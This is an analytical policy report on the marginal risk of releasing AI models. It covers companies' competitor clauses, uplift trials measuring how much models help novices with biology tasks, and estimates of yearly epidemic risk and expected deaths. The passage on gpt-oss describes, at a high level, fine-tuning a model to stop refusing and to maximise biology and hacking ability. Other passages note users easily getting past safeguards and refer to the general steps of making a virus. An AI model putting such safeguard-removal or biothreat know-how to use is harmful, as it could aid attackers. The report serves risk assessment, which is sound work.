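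GovAI thinks that even perfect assessments could weaken standards. One careless company could lower safeguards across the industry if others relaxed theirs to keep up. Many companies could also make small reductions in safeguards that are each defensible but add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

GovAI doubts that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Comparisons in transport normally set a minimum standard. For example, a European principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause can instead let a company use the worst practice in its industry to justify weaker measures. EU guidance on general-purpose AI does seem to permit one version of this argument,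 by letting a company consider openly available models when it decides how well to protect its own weights from theft. This makes some sense, since stealing a model gains an attacker little if an equally capable one is free to download.

Under the conditions OpenAI attached to its clause, it would first rigorously confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but its minimum protections still depend on what the least protective developer does. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause, as still the foundation of its approach.

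Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, and version 3.4 has applied since 8 July. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one developer stopped to improve safety while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI traces the exception for careless rivals to October 2024, so Anthropic is not quite accurate when it describes its previous policy as a promise to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever others did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard.

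The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on the marginal argument without disclosing it. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is small. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must publish how its models compare with rivals', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

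Competitors can now also push Anthropic's standards up. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable future models if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case for safety, or if all its rivals can make such a case and it cannot match them. The policy does not promise a delay when a close rival is careless, the case that worried GovAI, but it leaves Anthropic free to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

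Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the 2025 wording from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may no longer be current. An assessor who relies on one of these clauses should cite the version and its date.

### How much one developer adds

*marginal risk is bs* attacks the reasoning behind such clauses. Beyond his comparison with careless laboratories, Krueger argues that the right response to a shared danger is to agree to stop. He also argues that because there are between three and ten leading AI developers, each should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

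He is discussing the building of advanced AI, not only the release of weights. A commenter who replied to him on the forum LessWrong was discussing the same subject, and argued that one developer's share could be much smaller. The commenter imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and that system has only a 10% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it prevents the other developers from causing a disaster later. The chance of disaster is then 90% of the chance that at least one developer builds such a system.

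| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total rather than a third. Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to the post saying that his estimate was too high, partly because one disaster is enough and partly because developers use similar technology, so their systems may all turn out safe or all dangerous. He also noted that more competitors might make everyone take more risks, which would raise the share again.

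But he pointed out that his original estimate works better when the risk is small, as it is for rare catastrophes. If the 80% in the commenter's example is changed to 1% and everything else stays the same, two developers produce a 1.79% chance of disaster and three produce 2.67%. The third developer adds 0.88 percentage points, almost a third of the total. Small, independent risks nearly add up because two developers are unlikely to cause the same disaster. An assessor therefore cannot apply the commenter's conclusion to a danger with a yearly chance of 1% or less, unless the models would fail together.

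The 80% example also shows how this accounting can leave most of the risk unassigned. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that if it alone withdrew, the chance of disaster would fall by only 2.88 percentage points. Their three shares add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28%. GovAI describes how some courts deal with a similar problem. Suppose a worker develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine can argue that the worker would have died anyway, but some legal systems hold all of them liable.

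The commenter agreed that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, but denied that anyone uses it to justify building advanced AI. Developers build it, the commenter argued, because they think they improve the odds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. If he is right, the 80% and the 10% depend partly on developers' choices. A baseline that treats rivals' behaviour as settled has the same weakness, since it also takes choices as fixed. Anthropic's own definition of a marginal argument refers to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and Krueger disputes that those risks are unavoidable.

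### A second model of equal ability

The argument for a post-AI baseline is stronger for releasing open weights than for building AI in general. Nobody can recall a published model, so a terrorist who already has one gains little from a second with the same abilities, and banning the second would do little to stop them. A government that counted all the danger from both models against the second would include harm that banning it could not prevent. Unlike the developers in the commenter's example with a 1% chance, two such models do not create independent chances of disaster, because mostly the same attackers would use both.

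How much risk the second model adds depends on who could not use the first. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt an attack, and 60 of them know about the first model and have the hardware to run it. The second model is no more capable but runs on a laptop, so 20 more people can use it. The number of attackers with a capable model rises by a third, even though the two models would score the same on every test of ability. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, and they acknowledge that how easy a model is to use or train further could matter too.

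Defenders also argue that differences are easier to measure than totals. GovAI objects to competitor clauses but accepts this argument, and calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The correct answers needed to score the process and the AI system may be unavailable, too expensive or years away, so it is more practical to measure how the two differ. They mention that people often consider long-standing systems safe by convention. This is a weakness of any comparison with an existing system, since a new system can match an old one that was never safe.

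OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a good test of the defenders' position because it relied heavily on comparison. The researchers gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the model added to existing technology, reasoning that a developer can do little after publishing weights. They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, then judged its marginal risk small. But they warn that open-weight releases also need an absolute check, because risk creep could bring a series of them to a high or critical level of danger.

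An absolute check does not require anyone to estimate the probability of a pandemic. OpenAI had a threshold that it calls High, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. In the study, gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below that threshold. A developer can apply such a limit to each new model, however many similar ones are already public. Whether it would stop risk creep depends on what "extra help" is measured against. The limit stays fixed if the comparison is with a novice who has no AI, but it rises with every release if the comparison is with a novice who already has last year's open models.

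## Measuring how much the model helps an attacker

To measure uplift directly, researchers divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group gets the model, and the other gets only what the baseline allows, usually the internet. Researchers can't run a real attack as an experiment, so the task is a harmless stand-in for part of one. The difference in the groups' performance is the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues look for at the fourth step of their assessment.

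### From written plans to the laboratory

The 2024 trials tested written work rather than laboratory work. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams draft plans for a biological attack and found no significant difference between teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but an attacker could remove such refusals from an open-weight model. OpenAI set written tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI summarized the study for NTIA as showing "no significant marginal risk". With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Models have improved so much since then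 that both trials are now mainly of historical interest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Active Site tested this question in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so they were closer to an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards than to an ordinary chatbot.

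The volunteers worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Before being randomly assigned to groups, the volunteers had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but were not taught the laboratory work. They had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

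Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

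Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The point estimate is that AI made people slightly less likely to finish, but the result is also consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times. Only the difference in the table's last row was statistically significant.

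Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, after seeing the data, that pooled all five tasks. The estimated success rate with AI on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. So the models seem to have helped novices to start and to get further, but rarely to finish within eight weeks. An attacker without a deadline might benefit more than the main result suggests.

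### What stopped the novices

Specialists had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the volunteers managed it with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Most people got stuck at the DNA and virus tasks instead.

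Many volunteers failed the DNA task because they used the wrong materials. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then produced the right DNA, a success rate of 21%, which made poor lab technique look like the main problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many volunteers had requested the correct pieces along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41%.

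The 41% may slightly overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. But they made the choice entirely at a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. This matters more than the headline result for a release decision, because bad advice protects society only until the next model, whereas a shortage of manual skill might last for years. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift.

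A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience does not keep the public safe, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support. Five of the 76 people without any AI completed the core tasks, so the baseline on this proxy was already about one novice in 15.

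### Four times as accurate at a computer

The same month as Hong and colleagues, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved on a computer ("in silico"). Ten had no science background and answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and they mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

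Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted. The comparison favored the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

Both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, so better models do not explain the gap between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work, which is surely part of the explanation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants only had to produce answers, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A novice could therefore do well just by passing on what the model wrote. In a laboratory, someone who has the right answer still has to carry out the physical work.

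But the digital part of the laboratory trial also went badly, so the physical work can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used written problems that included the relevant facts, whereas Active Site's volunteers had to work out for themselves what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, and that using the models more did not predict success at the cell-growing task.

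The two studies also differed in how much data each person supplied. Participants in the computer study each answered many questions, so 57 people could produce a clear result. Each of Active Site's 153 volunteers supplied one yes or no on the main outcome, and only nine were a yes. But the computer study had looser controls. The ten volunteers without a science background alternated between conditions instead of being assigned at random, and a few people found some of the questions posted online. Flaws like these could shift the figure of 4.16, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

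Almost 90% of the people who used AI in the computer study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If safeguards are that weak, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk than it would if the safeguards were effective.

Desk tasks are also becoming less useful as tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that evaluators can no longer learn anything about new models from many biology test questions. The questions that are still informative are hard, and recent progress has been concentrated on them. Researchers think these tasks matter most for real-world risk.

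### What the stand-ins leave out

Neither study tested anything close to a whole attack. Active Site made the work easier for its volunteers than it would be for a criminal, who would also have to work in secret. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and had people do the tasks separately instead of as one project. Other conditions made the work harder. The volunteers could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eighth week, and four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to look at. An attacker could also use software that others build around a model to make it more useful.

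Nobody knows which set of omissions matters more. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, admits this in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He adds that the trial covered only one threat, novices attempting known laboratory work. Studying whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define.

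Another limitation is the baseline. Active Site compared AI with no AI, and none of these trials gave one group an open-weight model and the other a closed model with its safeguards on.

### Trials with 2026 models

Most published trials of newer models have gone back to testing written plans, but with more qualified people. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure.

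| Help available | Participants | Average number of fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, and about as well as the model alone. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would still be far from a working virus. The table also shows how noisy results from such small groups are. People using Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than people using its predecessor, but this is more likely due to chance and a shorter deadline (they had three days instead of four to complete the 16 hours) than to a worse model.

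In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so it is better evidence of how dangerous the plans were than of how much the model added.

Anthropic became more worried over the following months. In June it wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By its September report on Mythos 5.1, it was treating several of its models as able to give people with only a basic technical background significant help with known weapons. These judgements combine many tests, and none rests on a new laboratory trial as large as Active Site's.

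The delay has partly practical causes. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies launched four leading models. Righetti proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each launch can be trusted. He notes that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards once the trial's results are in, so it would not work for open-weight models.

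### What 153 people cannot show

A trial can miss an effect that is really there. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If q is the success rate without the model and p the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

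The 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%. In every row of this table the model doubles the success rate:

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Active Site planned its trial for conditions like those in the top row. Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, so about 75 people per group would be enough. The tasks were much harder than expected, which put the trial near the second row, with a sixth of the people it needed. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would raise the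 rate to about 17%, more than a quarter of the time.

No trial is large enough to measure a model's effect on the low success rates that matter in a catastrophe. Testing whether a model doubles a one-in-1,000 chance of success would take 47,000 novices, more than anyone will recruit. Yet doubling that chance would double the expected number of successful attackers, however many people try.

Even if nobody in a trial succeeds, the true success rate may be substantial. If each person has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial with no successes therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, an approximation called the rule of three. If none of 77 people succeed, the true rate could still be about 3.9%, and 1,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 39 successes. The rule is too rough for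 very small groups, but the exact formula still works. None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%.

Defenders of these trials can fairly reply that a bound is still useful. Before Active Site published its results, biology specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Only four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, which makes a true success rate above about 13% unlikely. That is evidence against a specific and widely held fear about the models of mid-2025, and Righetti says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk because of it. The trial also settled a disagreement about how well novices do without AI, so if a later trial found a gain of 15 percentage points, the result would be easier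 to interpret. Turning such a gain into a yearly risk takes further judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The bound covers one typical task, but an attack is a chain of tasks. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of six independent steps by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all six by about eight. The trial showed no sign of this compounding, since the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was 1.32 times. But the trial did not include the steps before and after those tasks, where AI might help more or less. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

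### The average volunteer and the ablest attacker

Uplift trials usually report an average, while a catastrophe needs one success. Suppose that 1,000 people would try to start a pandemic. Of these, 990 have no chance with or without the model. The other ten have some training and a lot of patience, and each has a 1% chance without the model and a 5% chance with it. (All of these figures are invented.)

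Although the average success rate across the 1,000 attackers rises only from 0.01% to 0.05%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from about 10% to 40%. If researchers drew 77 of them at random and gave them the model, there would be a 96% chance that none would succeed. Detecting the difference in average success rates would take about 29,000 people in each group, far more than the number of attackers.

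A sensible response is to recruit the most capable people instead of a broad sample, and to report the best results as well as the mean, because the mean can improve when the best result doesn't. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the average number of fatal errors was about a third lower with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but the best protocol had two fatal errors with either model. Each group had only ten or 12 people, so the best result depended heavily on who happened to take part, and this is weak evidence that the most capable people gained nothing.

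Anthropic would have considered that trial's result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors. This is a poor test for a rare catastrophe. If 11 of the 12 biologists had made five fatal errors each and one had made none, the average would have been 4.6, far above the threshold, even though one person would have had a protocol free of fatal errors. Anthropic used a better rule in its exercise with ten biologists, where a single credible plan made with substantial help from the model would have counted.

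It's less clear which attackers a model helps most. OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest that experts gain more from AI than students do, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that people with some university biology will gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought the opposite, that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that people may not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. Both views could be true of the same person. For instance, a virologist who knows nothing about engineering could use the model to fill that gap while catching its errors in virology. If so, a trial that recruits only novices misses some of the people a model helps most.

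### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Another approach is to test, without volunteers, how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model itself. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a team with expertise in training models, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that team, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to do as well as possible on biology and hacking.

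OpenAI compared its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with the original, with three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and below it on the other three. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. It did better than human experts on written questions about biological threats but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and o3 did at least as well on every test. None of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints.

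The conclusion that the marginal risk was small depended most on comparing gpt-oss with other open models. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did best in biology, although some of its leads were within the margin of error. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor web access, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. They did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so this error is a cautious one. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. This second error is more serious for a rare catastrophe, because the absolute check of whether the model falls below OpenAI's High threshold depends on having found the model's real limit. Most of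 the tests were also harmless substitutes for steps in an attack.

The study describes models as of August 2025. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They judged the best models of the time to be well below expert hackers in skill. Models have become much better at hacking since then. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, though only modestly above Mythos Preview. The gpt-oss result on hacking is therefore a poor guide to newer releases.

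OpenAI tested a model at its most dangerous, but with no people using it. Active Site tested novices using models that hadn't been trained to cause harm. An assessor should worry most about a trained biologist using a model that a capable team has fine-tuned to cause harm. Anthropic's protocol trial came closest to testing this, because its biologists used a version of Mythos Preview trained not to refuse, but the trial had only 12 participants and the model wasn't trained specifically for weapons work.

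## Estimating the probability and size of a catastrophe

An uplift trial measures how often volunteers complete a task. To calculate an expected loss, an assessor needs the yearly chance of a catastrophe with and without the model's release, and the number of deaths a catastrophe would cause. To derive these from a success rate, the assessor has to estimate how many people could attack, how many would try, how often releasing a pathogen would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Trials provide little evidence on any of these estimates.

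### From a success rate to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, estimates each link of this chain for one threat, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a known virus, releases it, and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The report leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

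The model multiplies six factors. It has separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

| Factor | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 biology PhDs, 20 million STEM graduates, 200 million others | The same |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% of PhDs, 1% of graduates, 0.1% of others | 40%, 11% and 1% |
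| Share of those who could also get past practical obstacles, such as the police | About two-thirds of PhDs, fewer of the rest | The same |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 for PhDs, 0.03 for graduates, 0.01 for others | 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |

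The right-hand column describes AI systems that pass two tests and have no safeguards. In the first test, a laboratory trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, a planning exercise, judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no gain near ten points, so the column was a scenario for later models.

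The rows do not multiply out exactly, because the bottom row comes from 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

In the model, AI raises the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people have no biology doctorate, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to try. Multiplying the baseline risk by the uplift from a trial would therefore give the wrong answer even if the trial were perfect.

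AI could also change how many people try. If it only raised STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, the estimate would be fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it only raised willingness, to one attempt a year per million capable people, the estimate would stay below 33,000. Both changes together would raise it above 100,000. A trial can't detect a change in willingness, because everyone in it has agreed to take part.

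Willingness is also the factor with the worst data. Righetti found two rough guides in comparable events. The first comes from Rose Hadshar, who built a database of past cases and concluded that about two STEM graduates might have switched to an agent that causes epidemics. Righetti treated this as two attempts in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 a year per million STEM graduates. The second is plots by Americans to assassinate their president, which are about ten times as common, at 32 in 400 million person-years. Public records also miss many cases. They show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

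Six specialists and five superforecasters then reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it, a little below Righetti's. They had read Righetti's draft first, and he acknowledges that it may have anchored them, so their figures support his less strongly than independent estimates would. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

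### Three estimates of the extra risk

Forecasters can also estimate the final probability directly, without working through the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports similar results for the superforecasters.

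Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people later that year for Active Site's trial, their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The later survey asked different people a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But the result suggests that people change their estimates less when an AI system passes a test than they say they will beforehand.

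After the 2025 trial's results were available, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, and at 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded.

Williams and colleagues also had specialists estimate the effect of safeguards. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. One set would require companies to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The other would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

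The 0.4% figure assumes that no open-weight release has taken place, so it cannot serve as an estimate for one. DNA companies could still screen orders after a release, so the drop of 0.85 points is not the marginal risk of publishing the weights either.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 post, is the only one of the three that directly addresses publication. The post compares a world where anyone can download models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with one where such models stay closed behind strong safeguards. It puts the difference at about 100,000 expected deaths a year. (Greenblatt thinks the benefits of release may still outweigh them.)

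| | Williams and colleagues | Righetti | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | Pandemic like Covid-19 |
| What changes | AI passes a virology test | AI gives laboratory and planning help, without safeguards | Weights of a dangerous model become public |
| Extra yearly chance | 1.2 points | About 0.85 points | "Somewhat more than 0.1%" |
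| Deaths per event | At least 100,000 | 2.5 million | About 30 million |
| Extra expected deaths a year | Not estimated | 12,000 | About 100,000 |

The three estimates are not independent, because Righetti helped write the survey and used its results in his own model. They also cover different events, since the survey's "human-caused" epidemics include those started by states and by laboratory accidents, which Righetti's model leaves out.

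Greenblatt's inputs also do not produce the post's total of 100,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1% yearly chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000. Reaching 100,000 would take either a yearly chance of about 0.33%, which is higher than "somewhat more than 0.1%" suggests, or an average of 100 million deaths per pandemic at the lower probability. Greenblatt gives two reasons to expect more harm: some pandemics would be far worse than Covid-19, and a well-publicised attack could inspire imitators. Either could account for the difference, but Greenblatt does not quantify them and calls the whole estimate "quite uncertain". Citations of the 100,000 figure should mention that the stated inputs account for about a third of it.

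These figures each cover a single year, and the risk may change from year to year. *Returns to Science* is about research funding, but it includes a useful conversion of older forecasts.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculated yearly risks from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists in the tournament expected the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to nearly double between the 2020s and 2030–2050, then decline.

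### Why the assumed size matters so much

Suppose an assessor accepts the specialists' rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, which is 1.2 percentage points. The expected number of extra deaths still depends on how many people each epidemic kills:

| Deaths per epidemic | Where the figure comes from | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The minimum that counts in the survey | 1,200 |
| 1.4 million | The size that Righetti's totals imply | About 17,000 |
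| 30 million | Greenblatt's figure for Covid-19 | 360,000 |

The highest result is 300 times the lowest, although both use the same probability. The lowest is a minimum because an epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people. A survey that collects only the probability of passing a threshold cannot provide an expected loss, however accurate the forecasts are.

Righetti's model shows the same effect. In a further scenario where AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the assumed death toll per epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, almost entirely because of the higher death toll per epidemic.

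Epidemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so choosing a typical size does not solve the problem. Most epidemics are small, but the few enormous ones largely determine the average. Righetti cites a 2021 study by Marani and colleagues, who found that epidemics since 1600 follow a Pareto distribution. In such a distribution, each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor.

To see what this does to an average, suppose that factor is ten. Count only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and let the largest possible one kill 8 billion:

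| Deaths | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 90% | 230,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 9% | 230,000 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 0.9% | 230,000 |
| Over 100 million | 0.1% | 540,000 |

The average epidemic on this list kills about 1.2 million people, but the median one kills 200,000. The deadliest one in 1,000 epidemics accounts for more than two-fifths of the expected deaths. An assessor who multiplied the median epidemic's death toll by the probability of an epidemic would get about a sixth of the true expected loss.

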